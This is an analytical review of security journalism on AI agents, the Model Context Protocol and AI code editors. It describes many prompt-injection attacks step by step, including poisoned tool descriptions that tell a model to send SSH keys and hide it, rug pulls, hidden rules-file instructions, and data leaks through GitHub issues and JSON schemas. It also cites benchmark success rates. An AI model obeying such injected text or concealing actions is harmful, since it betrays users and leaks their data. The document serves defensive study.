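# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on security flaws in AI agents, the Model Context Protocol and coding assistants

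## Lakshmanan's reporting and how it presents AI agents

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist who covers cybersecurity for The Hacker News, a news site for information security professionals. During 2024 and 2025, the site published a series of articles on security flaws in AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to take actions such as reading files, sending email or running commands. The articles cover chat assistants, programming tools, web browsers and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A recurring claim is that organisations that adopt such systems enlarge their attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker can try to get into or influence a system.

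Lakshmanan's undated personal page lists a master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University, a bachelor's degree in computer science, and earlier work as a programmer at Infosys and Goldman Sachs. He has also researched disinformation at the company Logically and reported for the technology site The Next Web, which still lists his articles on phishing and Android malware.

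The Hacker News says Mohit Kumar founded it on 1 November 2010. It is unrelated to the discussion forum Hacker News. On its *About* page, the publisher claims 50 million readers a year, from chief information security officers to consultants and resellers.

Many copies of the site's articles circulate without an author's name. Reposts that keep the byline confirm that Lakshmanan wrote two articles, *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024) and *Researchers uncover 30-plus flaws in AI coding tools enabling data theft* (December 2025). An August 2025 article on the code editor Cursor and two 2024 articles on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT have no confirmed author beyond the outlet.

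### Agents, prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that supplies a list of tools, checks the model's output for a request to use one, carries out the request, and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Claude Computer Use, which Anthropic released in October 2024, gave the model the tools of an ordinary computer. *ZombAIs*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that the model works from screenshots and can run commands.

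The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of a web page and the output of a tool as one sequence of text. Developers label the passages and train models to give the user's words priority, but the labels are not a firm barrier because the model has no separate channel for commands. A database program, by contrast, can keep a query strictly separate from the values a visitor types into a form.

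Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a comment in program code. The Hacker News' *GitLab Duo Vulnerability* describes one such case. Researchers at Legit Security showed that a hidden comment in a software project could alter the answers that GitLab's coding assistant gave to other people. The attacker only had to leave text where the assistant would later read it, and needed no access to the victim's computer.

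MCP adds further places of that sort. The standard divides the work between three pieces of software:

- The host is the application that a person uses, for example a code editor.
- The client is a component inside the host that keeps up the connection to a server.
- The MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of a company's chat messages, and describes them to the model.

*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes what happens when a client connects to a server. The client asks which tools the server has, the server returns a description of each, and the client adds the descriptions to the model's context, the text the model works from. When the model later requests a tool, the client forwards the request, the server carries it out, and the result also enters the context. The server therefore supplies text to the model at two points, and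 Tenable, another security company, lists both tool descriptions and tool responses as routes for prompt injection. Because the descriptions arrive before any tool is used, Trail of Bits concluded that a hostile server can influence a model that never calls on it. Other researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

News reports of software flaws usually include a CVE identifier and a severity score. The identifier, such as CVE-2025-54135, consists of a year and a serial number, and lets vendors, researchers and customers know that they are discussing the same flaw. Each identifier also has a public record. NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could get Cursor to write a sensitive settings file without the user's approval, and lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135*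 (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, adds the class of weakness (command injection) and a severity score of 8.5.

That score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how much access and user involvement the attack requires, and how much damage it can do. It does not measure how many people run the software or whether anyone has exploited the flaw. On 5 August 2025, another public register, GCVE (2025), carried a separate assessment of the same flaw that listed known exploitation as "none".

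The system works well for a defect in a particular version of a product, which a later version can fix. It works less well for prompt injection, because the underlying weakness is in how the model handles text. Of the more than 30 flaws that Lakshmanan covered in December 2025, 24 had identifiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was among the products that had no identifier for a listed attack, and the response in its case was a security warning.

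### How an article is built

The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) is typical of this reporting. It opens with the flaw and its worst consequence, remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The second paragraph gives the CVE identifier, the CVSS score of 7.2 and the nickname MCPoison, chosen by the security company Check Point. The article then quotes Cursor's advisory, briefly defines MCP, and shows in four bulleted steps how an attacker could swap a harmless configuration for a malicious one after the user had approved it. The outlet explains in its own words that Cursor kept trusting an approved configuration even after someone had changed it, and reports that a new version fixes the flaw by asking for approval at every change. After another quotation from Check Point, the article summarizes other recent findings, eight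 of them in a bulleted list.

The form is quick, which helps working readers. Check Point published Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) on 5 August 2025, and The Hacker News lists its article under the same date. Within a few hundred words, an administrator learns what the attacker must already be able to do, what goes wrong, and which version to install. The digest at the end helps readers keep up with research scattered over dozens of company blogs.

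However, the article shows no sign of independent testing. Its account of the flaw rests on Check Point's research and Cursor's advisory, and it does not mention whether anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The Hacker News mentions that Aim Labs and two other firms had exposed further weaknesses in Cursor a few days earlier, but gives no severity scores for them. Tenable listed Aim's flaw at 8.5 and Check Point's at 7.2, so the one in the headline was less severe by that measure. The outlet also reported that version 1.3 had fixed the earlier weaknesses, whereas the US database gives 1.3.9 as the first safe version for Aim's. An administrator who relied on the article alone might have stopped updating too soon.

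Another problem is that the items in the closing list are hardly comparable. One, a test of more than 100 language models in which 45% of the code samples failed security checks, concerns the quality of the code models write. Another, an Anthropic study of how models pass traits to other models through training data, does not describe an attack on a user. Both are listed alongside working attacks on chatbots, with no indication of which should worry the reader most. Research that compares products takes longer to appear. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) examined several major MCP clients for the same features, including user warnings, isolation of running code and audit logs, and graded each client's risk on a common scale. It appeared in March 2026, seven months after the Cursor article.

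### Where the material comes from

Much of the research comes from companies that sell protection against the dangers they describe, including Check Point, Tenable and Trend Micro. Their staff also provide many of the quotations. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek* topic page, for example, includes statements that Check Point and KnowBe4, which sells security training, had "shared with The Hacker News". Such firms have an interest in making a finding sound grave, which is a reason to discount their descriptions of its severity more than their facts. The vendor of the flawed product often confirms the facts, as Cursor did in its advisory on MCPoison before changing its software. Other findings come from academics and from individual researchers such as Rehberger. Lakshmanan sometimes obtains comment directly, as he did from Ari Marzouk, the researcher behind the December 2025 disclosures.

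The outlet has commercial ties to the same industry. On its contact page, The Hacker News lists an address for Lakshmanan among those for news tips, invites press releases, and offers articles and placements for sale. Under the outlet's *Advertising Deliverables Guidelines*, security companies can buy an "Organic Article", which runs in the main news feed alongside regular articles and may not mention competitors or compare products. This does not show that a company paid for any of the news articles on AI agents, but it does mean that the feed presents reporting and paid material in much the same way.

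### From leaked text to commands

Three articles from 2024 show the subject changing, and the main finding in each came from Rehberger's work. The earliest is The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024), which the security company Vumetric's news digest, *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw That Enabled Data Theft* (2024), dates to 27 August. It describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attacker shares a document containing hidden instructions that make Copilot search for more of the victim's emails and documents. Copilot then writes what it finds into a link, using invisible characters. If the victim clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker's server. Copilot was already using a search tool, but the theft still depended on the victim's click.

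Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, is less flattering to Microsoft than the Hacker News article, which reported that Microsoft had addressed the issues after "responsible disclosure in January 2024". According to Rehberger's timeline, Microsoft closed the January report within a day as low severity and opened an internal case only in February, after a second report had demonstrated the whole attack on sales data. The article describes the flaw as "now-patched" at the top, but Rehberger added that prompt injection, the first step of the attack, was still possible after the fix.

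The Hacker News published *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) a month later, and the Austrian security team CERT.at included it in its daily digest, *Tageszusammenfassung* (2024), on 25 September. Rehberger had planted instructions in the memory that ChatGPT keeps between conversations, using a web page or document that the user asked ChatGPT to analyse. The macOS app then sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in later chats. OpenAI closed the route by which the data left. The news article omits some background that Rehberger gives in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI had introduced a check on unsafe web addresses at the end of 2023 to stop a common form of such leaks, so the September finding was a new way to exploit a problem that OpenAI already knew about.

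In both cases the attacker obtained text, but Lakshmanan's article of 9 December 2024 reports an attack that took control of a computer. Rehberger had used prompt injection to make Claude Computer Use download a remote-control program, run it, and connect the machine to a server the attacker controlled. The damage could therefore extend beyond what the assistant could read to anything the computer could do.

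The article's layout barely reflects this shift. Lakshmanan leads with a flaw in the DeepSeek chatbot that could expose a user's account, and introduces the Claude finding halfway down with the words "The development comes as". He also leaves out two of Rehberger's qualifications. Rehberger noted that Computer Use was a beta feature, which makes the finding less alarming, and that the demonstration illustrated a fundamental design problem in such agents generally, which makes it more alarming. A reader deciding whether to install an agent would have wanted to know both.

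### The attack-surface framing

The term "attack surface" appears once in these three articles, when Lakshmanan quotes Rehberger in December 2024 as saying, "Decade-old features are providing unexpected attack surface to GenAI application." Rehberger was referring to one such feature, control codes that can hijack a terminal window when a language model prints them.

By August 2025 The Hacker News was using the phrase itself. In the unsigned article on Cursor, it wrote that the growing use of AI in business was "broadening the attack surface to various emerging risks", and named seven, from supply chain attacks and prompt injection to hallucinations and inappropriate responses. This uses "attack surface" loosely. A hallucination, in which a model makes something up, can harm a company that relies on it, but does not in itself give an attacker a way in. The sentence also introduces the article's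 list of other findings, and its breadth arguably owes something to their variety.

The December 2025 version, which carries Lakshmanan's byline, is narrower and better supported. He writes in The Hacker News that the findings show how AI tools "expand the attack surface of development machines", often because a model cannot tell a user's instructions from outside content. He specifies which machines are at risk and how, and Marzouk's research supports the claim. The features that Marzouk abused had been in code editors for years and were treated as safe. They became useful to an attacker once an agent that outside text could influence was able to operate them. However, Lakshmanan does not measure how much the attack surface has grown, and a larger attack surface does not necessarily mean more successful attacks.

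The people quoted in the articles often make stronger claims than Lakshmanan does. In the Cursor article, Dor Sarig of Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security products, says the risk from jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) "escalates significantly" as models enter business software. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security says assistants like GitLab Duo "inherit not just context — but risk". The outlet prints both remarks without endorsing or challenging them. This framing also appears outside The Hacker News. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, reported for Infosecurity Magazine on a similar warning from Sophos, also a security vendor.

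The articles use alarming vocabulary but also include a good deal of reassuring detail, usually lower down. The Hacker News routinely reports fixes and at times notes the absence of known attacks. In August 2026, for example, it reported that the researchers who found a flaw called CoSnitch in Microsoft's consumer Copilot had seen no evidence of its use in the wild. The outlet has also covered defensive uses of attack techniques. *Researchers Demonstrate How MCP Prompt Injection Can Be Used*, published on 30 April 2025, described Tenable's work on turning the techniques behind MCP attacks into security tools, including some that help identify malicious tools.

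## Attacks through the Model Context Protocol

The Hacker News' article of 30 April 2025 briefly described three attacks on MCP: tool poisoning, rug pulls and interference between servers. It gave no CVE identifiers for them, because all three work on software that behaves as its developers intended. The headline refers to "Both Attack and Defense", but the web address contains "experts uncover critical", which suggests that the article first had a more alarming headline.

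### Poisoned descriptions, rug pulls and shadowing

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, published on 1 April 2025. The Hacker News used the term four weeks later without naming them.

In this attack, the attacker controls an MCP server and hides instructions in the definition of one of its tools. Invariant Labs built a tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the server in an extra input called "sidenote". One file held credentials for other MCP servers, and the other was a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines. The researchers added instructions for the model to keep this secret and talk about arithmetic instead. When they connected the tool to the code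 editor Cursor, the agent sent both files.

Cursor asked the user for approval first, but it showed them little more than the tool's name, while the model had the full description. Even the expanded view of the dialog left out the key that the agent was about to send, so a user could approve what looked like a sum without knowing that the key would be stolen. Showing every input in full would have given an attentive user a chance to notice, although Invariant Labs pointed out that an attacker could also have the model encode the data.

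In a rug pull, the attacker first offers an honest tool and changes its description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs compared this to a known problem with public software libraries, where an attacker can add harmful code to a package that people already trust. It proposed that the client keep a digital fingerprint of each description and check it before using the tool. This would expose a later change, but not a tool that was malicious from the start. The Hacker News, quoting the security company SentinelOne, described a related weakness in which an agent can reuse the permissions a user has given a tool without asking again, so one informed decision also covers later actions that the user never sees.

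The third attack, which the article calls cross-server tool shadowing, uses one server to change how the agent treats another server's tools. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. The agent then sent every message to that address, even when the user had specified a different recipient. The agent never had to run the malicious tool. The visible record showed only the trusted email tool, and the wrong address appeared only among that tool's inputs.

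The Hacker News summarizes these attacks accurately but doesn't mention that they require someone to connect the agent to a malicious server, or to one that later becomes malicious, and that the agent must have access to something worth stealing. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, called its finding a "critical vulnerability". Its experiments showed that the attacks could work in one popular client, but not how often they would succeed.

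### Tenable's logging and blocking tools

The same article led with a more constructive use of the technique, from Tenable's *MCP Prompt Injection*. The researcher Ben Smith wrote a tool whose description contained an instruction to run it before any other tool. Each time the model complied, the tool recorded the name and description of the tool about to run, its server, and the user's request. Smith also wrote a version that looked for a particular tool name and instructed the model not to run that tool. A third tool prompted the model to list other tools whose descriptions contained an instruction to run them first, which could help a researcher find a poisoned description.

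Some models always ran the logging tool first, some did so occasionally, and others did so only when Smith asked about it. The Hacker News included Smith's explanation that language models are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. But it described the blocking tool as "a firewall of sorts that blocks unauthorized tools", whereas Smith wrote of the model's response to the blocking request, "Sometimes it respects this!" A real firewall works whether or not the program it restrains complies. Smith acknowledged that the host application or the servers could log tool calls directly. That would be a sounder basis for a security product than his method, which is better suited to research.

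The article also reported that Trustwave SpiderLabs had found a similar weakness in Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents. A compromised agent could exaggerate its abilities so that other agents would send it every task and the user's data.

### Poison in the rest of the schema and in error messages

In June, The Hacker News (2025) reported that CyberArk, an identity security company, had extended tool poisoning beyond a tool's description. The article, which led with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, quotes CyberArk's Simcha Kosman as saying that "every part of the tool schema is a potential injection point". The schema is the structured definition that a server sends for each tool, including its name, its inputs and their types, and which inputs are mandatory.

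The original research gives a more mixed picture. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, tested four parts of the schema in Cursor:

- Instructions in the field for an input's type failed, because Cursor rejected the invalid definition.
- Instructions in the list of mandatory inputs influenced the model, but Cursor then blocked the call because it contained an unknown input.
- Instructions in an extra field that is not part of the standard definition worked.
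- An input whose name described the contents of a private key also worked, with no other instruction anywhere in the tool.

Strict checking by the client stopped one attack and interrupted another. The news article mentions neither result, although both are useful to developers. Kosman noted that the MCP specification does not require such checks, so other clients might be more exposed. Checking the format would not have caught the last attack, because the input's name was valid.

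Kosman's second technique puts the instructions in the tool's output and leaves its whole definition clean. For example, a calculator tool responds to an ordinary sum with an error message that it needs the contents of the user's private key. To resolve the error, the model reads the key with a file tool from another server and tries again. The calculator then returns the right answer, and the user sees nothing unusual.

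In a variant, the false error comes from an outside weather service that the tool consults. The tool's own code is then harmless too, and the service can return normal results until it detects real use. A scan of tool descriptions before installation would miss both versions. The defence has to operate while the agent is running, for instance by flagging any attempt to open a private file right after an error. Like Invariant Labs' experiments, Kosman's were demonstrations and did not establish a success rate.

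### How a public issue led to private data

The June article also covered an attack that needs no malicious server at all. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated it on 26 May with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with a user's code repositories. The researchers used Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus, and a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. The attack went as follows:

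1. The attacker opened an issue, a kind of bug report, in the public repository and put instructions for the agent in its text. GitHub allows anyone to open issues in a public repository.
2. The owner of the account asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent fetched them through the MCP server and read the attacker's text.
4. Following those instructions, it used the owner's access to read the private repositories.
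5. It put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The leaked material included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Users could have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop asks for their approval by default before each tool call. Invariant Labs wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gave no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported more cautiously that the researchers "suspect" this of many users, and that developers who check each action can avoid the attack. The Hacker News did not mention the approval step, so its readers could easily have concluded that asking about the issues was enough to cause the leak.

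The outlet explained that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. Every request that reached GitHub looked legitimate, because the agent used the owner's credentials and the owner was entitled to read the issues, read the private repositories and open a pull request. The sequence was harmful because a stranger's text had prompted the last two steps. GitHub's server cannot detect that, because it happens inside the agent. An agent might also read private data from GitHub and leak it through an unrelated service.

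Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had described the general problem as a combination of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. Invariant Labs proposed breaking that combination by limiting an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped this attack, but it would also hinder legitimate work across several repositories.

GitHub has since added partial defences. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and similar secrets and block any that contained them. It acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data, so the salary in the demonstration would still have leaked. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible text from issues and pull requests by default. It also added an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds material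 in public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code.

Lockdown mode would block the route that Invariant Labs used, so a change on the server can do more than The Hacker News' summary implied. However, it also stops the agent from reading bug reports from outsiders, which are often the reason for having it look at the issues. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), the mode also had a flaw that could make a server with several users run its lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

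### Ordinary bugs in MCP software

The Hacker News often reports these attacks alongside conventional programming errors in MCP software. Conventional errors do not involve misleading a model, and an update usually fixes them.

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing MCP servers, had such an error. It consists of a web page for the developer and a background process that can start other programs. The background process did not check who was sending it commands (The Hacker News, 2025). If a developer visited a malicious website while Inspector was running, the site could send commands to it and take over the computer. The attack relied on a 19-year-old weakness in how browsers handle the network address 0.0.0.0. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) called it one of the first critical flaws of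 its kind in Anthropic's MCP software. Version 0.14.1 fixed it on 13 June 2025, two weeks before that report came out.

DNS rebinding is another way to attack programs of this type. A browser normally stops one website from reading another's data, and it tells sites apart by their names. The attacker registers a name, serves a malicious page from it, and then changes the name's network address to that of the victim's own computer. The browser still treats both addresses as the same site, so the page's code can now communicate with an MCP server on that computer. The June article recommended two standard precautions, requiring authentication and checking which website a request comes from, and the Inspector update added both.

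Lakshmanan himself wrote about the third case, as the byline in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) confirms. His article of 10 July 2025 covered mcp-remote, an open-source program that connects applications to MCP servers on other machines. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains the flaw. When a server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens without checking it properly. A malicious server could use a specially written address to make a Windows computer run any command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had only limited control over what they did. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6, and version 0.1.16 fixes it.

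The attack works only if the user connects to a malicious or hijacked server, or connects without encryption while an attacker is on the same network. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) listed exploitation as "none" on 9 July, the day JFrog published its research.

The headline on Lakshmanan's article described the flaw as "Impacting 437,000+ Downloads". A download count shows that a program is popular, so a flaw in it deserves prompt attention, but it does not measure how many people are exposed. One developer may download the same program many times, automated systems download new copies whenever they build software, and a total may include versions without the flaw. The count also does not measure how many users ever connected to an untrusted server.

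*MCP Horror Stories*, a series by Docker, which sells software for running MCP servers, described the same flaw as an attack that "Compromised 437,000 Environments". That figure is the number of downloads, which doesn't show how many environments were compromised.

Some cases combine both kinds of weakness. The Hacker News' article on MCP Inspector also covered a database server that Anthropic had published as an example of how to use MCP. Trend Micro found that a conventional error in the server let an attacker store malicious instructions in the database, where an agent would later read them as trusted data. Developers had copied the project more than 5,000 times, and Anthropic had archived it without a fix. Correcting the code would block this route, but the agent would still be vulnerable to malicious instructions that reached the database some other way.

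### How often the attacks succeed

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) followed the early demonstrations with tests built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, the researchers added a poisoned tool description to the legitimate ones, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded which tools it tried to use. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the instruction hidden in the poisoned description.

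Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 34.3%. That model refused more often than any other, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the hidden instruction, not because it detected the danger.

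Attacks that changed a detail of an action the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, worked in 46.7% of cases. Getting the model to perform an unrelated action in response to a loosely connected request worked in 26.7%. This difference fits Invariant Labs' email experiment, in which the agent appeared to do exactly what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions that an older benchmark had hidden in tool results and put them in tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. The successful descriptions also specified when the model should act and gave a plausible reason.

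These figures measure how readily a model complies with an attack, not how often users lose data. The tests had no approval dialog, and the researchers recorded which tool calls the model chose without checking whether the data was actually stolen. However, they did not tailor their attacks to particular defences, as a determined attacker might.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real use by having agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as financial analysis and web searches, on real MCP servers. It tested 13 models on 245 cases covering 20 types of attack. Overall attack success rates ranged from 29.8% against Qwen3-235B to 48.2% against o4-mini, with 37.6% against GPT-5 and 31.4% against Claude Sonnet 4. Poisoned descriptions that redirected the agent to a different tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with an average of 19.1% for other forms of tool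 poisoning.

The overall rates should be interpreted with care. About an eighth of the cases assumed that the attacker had already tampered with the host application. Unsurprisingly, those attacks succeeded 81.9% of the time, which raises the average but reveals little about malicious servers. The agents also completed few of their assigned tasks, 21.2% at best, partly because nearly half the attacks aimed to make them fail.

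Both studies found signs that more capable models can be easier to attack, perhaps because they follow instructions more faithfully. The evidence is inconsistent, though. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%, but Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning models and others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the agents people use in late 2026.

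In its article on MCP Inspector, The Hacker News quoted the security company Backslash Security as saying that standing instructions to be sceptical could protect agents against malicious servers. In the second study, Zong and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding a safety warning to each user request. The attacks' average success rate fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warning helped against attempts to steal credentials or run harmful code, but attacks using a tool whose name resembled that of a trusted tool became more successful.

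## Flaws in AI code editors and coding assistants

Several researchers tested their poisoned MCP tools in Cursor, an AI code editor (a programming environment with a built-in agent). Such editors interest attackers because the agent works with the developer's permissions, so it can read the passwords and keys on the developer's computer, run commands, and change code that other people will later install.

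Coding assistants also write insecure code when no attacker is involved. In August 2025, The Hacker News listed this problem's failure rate as 45%, ranging from 38% for Python to 72% for Java.

### Hidden instructions in project material

Many development teams keep a rules file in their project that tells the coding agent what style and practices to follow. Karliner (2025), a co-founder of Pillar Security, showed in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* how an attacker could use one to plant malicious code. Karliner added instructions to a harmless-looking rules file, using Unicode characters that a model can read but people cannot see. When the user requested a simple web page, Cursor's agent produced one that loaded a script from an outside site. The hidden instructions presented the script as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it, so the agent's reply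 left it out. Pillar named the technique Rules File Backdoor and also demonstrated it in GitHub Copilot.

The script was visible in the finished page, so a developer who read the code could have found it. Cursor and GitHub replied that users are responsible for checking what the tools suggest, but this does not address the rules file, which looked clean even to someone reviewing it on GitHub. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden text. The Hacker News (2025) had covered the attack in March, before this change. It also dated the disclosure to vendors to 2024, a year earlier than Pillar's own timeline does.

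According to The Hacker News (2025), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a README file, the introduction that comes with most software projects. The instructions did not show on GitHub, but when a user asked Cursor to download the project and help set it up, the agent searched the user's files for keys and sent them to the attacker. Cursor also let users list commands that the agent must not run automatically, but Backslash Security got round this list by encoding a command or putting quotation marks inside it. Cursor replaced the list with one of permitted commands, which is harder to evade because an unfamiliar command no longer runs by default.

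In GitLab, hidden text could do more than change the assistant's answers. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how it leaked private code:

1. The attacker hid an instruction in a merge request, a proposed change to the code, in a public project.
2. The victim asked Duo an ordinary question about the file.
3. Duo, which could see everything the victim could, followed the instruction and fetched code from a private project.
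4. Duo encoded this code and put it in the web address of an image in its answer.
5. The victim's browser tried to load the image, which sent the code to the attacker's server.

The last step worked because GitLab displayed Duo's answers line by line. The page converted the text to HTML before the whole answer had arrived, so the browser rendered tags that should have appeared as plain text. A filter removed scripts but allowed images. The Hacker News wrote that the injected code could be "executed on the user's browser", which suggests a more powerful attack than the one Legit Security demonstrated. The hidden instruction contained the address of a private merge request, which a real attacker would have had to know or guess.

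In *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, Willison called this "yet another example" of a classic attack that uses images to send data out. GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside sites. Legit Security wrote that GitLab had also fixed the prompt injection, but the patch it describes only blocks the route for sending data out.

### Misplaced trust in settings

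Cursor keeps its list of MCP servers in a settings file. An entry can contain a command that starts a server, so anyone who can change the file can choose a program for Cursor to run. Two of the flaws that The Hacker News covered in August 2025 came from this arrangement.

Aim Labs named one of these flaws CurXecute. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) demonstrates it with Cursor connected to the workplace chat app Slack. The attacker posted a message in a public channel, and the user asked the agent to summarize recent messages. The attacker's message led the agent to propose an "improvement" to the settings file. Cursor saved the edit and started the new entry before the user could respond, so rejecting the edit made no difference.

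The official NVD record describes a slightly different flaw, in which Cursor required approval to edit an existing settings file of this type in the project folder but not to create a new one. Abu and The Hacker News both gave 1.3 as the fixed version, but the record lists 1.3.9, which is safer to rely on.

The severity score varies too. The article's 8.6 matches GitHub's original record, but GCVE also shows a later 8.5 from GitHub and a 9.8 from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST rated the attack as easy and assumed the attacker needed no prior access, while GitHub rated it as difficult and assumed some access. Since scores for the same flaw can differ this much, small differences between scores are not very meaningful.

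The other flaw, MCPoison, does not involve misleading a language model at all. In the demonstration by Charikov and colleagues, the attacker could change files in a project that the victim shared:

1. The attacker added an MCP configuration with a harmless command that only printed text.
2. The victim opened the project, and Cursor asked for approval of the new entry. The victim agreed.
3. The attacker kept the entry's name but replaced its command with one that gave the attacker control of the victim's computer.
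4. When the victim next updated or reopened the project, Cursor ran the new command without asking, because it had tied the approval to the name alone.
5. Cursor ran the command again every time the victim opened the project.

The swap resembles a rug pull, except that the attacker changes the command that starts the server instead of a tool's description. Version 1.3 asks for approval after every change, even an added space. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version to confirm the fix. The fix protects only users who read the changed command before approving it.

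In September, The Hacker News' *Secure Development* page listed another Cursor weakness of this kind. Cursor came with a security setting switched off, so opening a malicious project could be enough to run an attacker's code.

### IDEsaster

The flaws that Lakshmanan reported in December 2025 abuse ordinary features of the editor the agent runs in, whereas CurXecute changed the agent's settings. Marzouk found them over six months and named them IDEsaster, after IDE, the abbreviation for "integrated development environment".

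The attacks combine three elements. Prompt injection gets the attacker's instructions to the model, for instance through a web address the user pastes in or an MCP server. The agent can carry out those instructions because of auto-approval, a setting that lets it take certain actions without asking each time. Its action then triggers a legitimate feature of the editor, which leaks data or runs a command.

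One attack uses JSON, a common format for structured data. A JSON file can link to a schema, a separate document that defines what the file should contain, and the editor downloads the schema to check the file. The injected text makes the agent read a sensitive file and then write a JSON file whose schema is on the attacker's server. The editor automatically requests the schema, and the request carries the stolen data. The agent itself has only read one file and written another, so a safeguard that monitors whether the agent sends data out could easily miss the theft.

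The Hacker News describes three techniques and names the products in which Marzouk found each one:

| Feature abused | Result | Products named |
|---|---|---|
| Remote JSON schema | Data leak | Cursor, Roo Code, JetBrains Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro.dev, Claude Code |
| Editor settings file | Attacker's code runs | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed.dev, Claude Code |
| Workspace configuration file | Attacker's code runs | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code |

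The settings technique changes where the editor looks for a helper program, such as the one that checks PHP code, so the editor runs the attacker's file instead. The workspace technique overrides the settings for a project made up of several folders.

Marzouk told the outlet that the attack chains affected "each and every AI IDE tested". The total of more than 30 flaws is less impressive than it sounds because it counts the same technique separately in different products. The article lists ten CVE identifiers, which cover only three techniques. This overlap arguably makes the finding more important, since it shows that competing companies made the same mistake. The article does not give a success rate for the prompt injection that starts each attack.

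Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, a summary of Marzouk's research report, reported that the flaws allowed data theft and, "in some cases", remote code execution. Lakshmanan's opening sentence is a little less careful. It gives the two outcomes equal weight, although his own list includes a technique that only leaks data.

Lakshmanan reports that both techniques that run code require the agent to be able to write files without approval, and that this is the default for files inside the project. A developer who had never changed a setting could therefore be exposed. The user normally has to give the agent a task that leads it to the malicious text, so his phrase "without any user interaction" applies only to what happens after that.

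Anthropic responded with the security warning for Claude Code, while Amazon changed its software. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) is a bulletin that mainly answers posts on Embrace The Red, but it also thanks Marzouk under the pseudonym MaccariTA. Injected instructions had been able to run code in Amazon's code editor Kiro in both its Supervised and Autopilot modes. Since version 0.1.42, Kiro has asked for confirmation of those actions in Supervised mode, but the bulletin mentions no such check in Autopilot.

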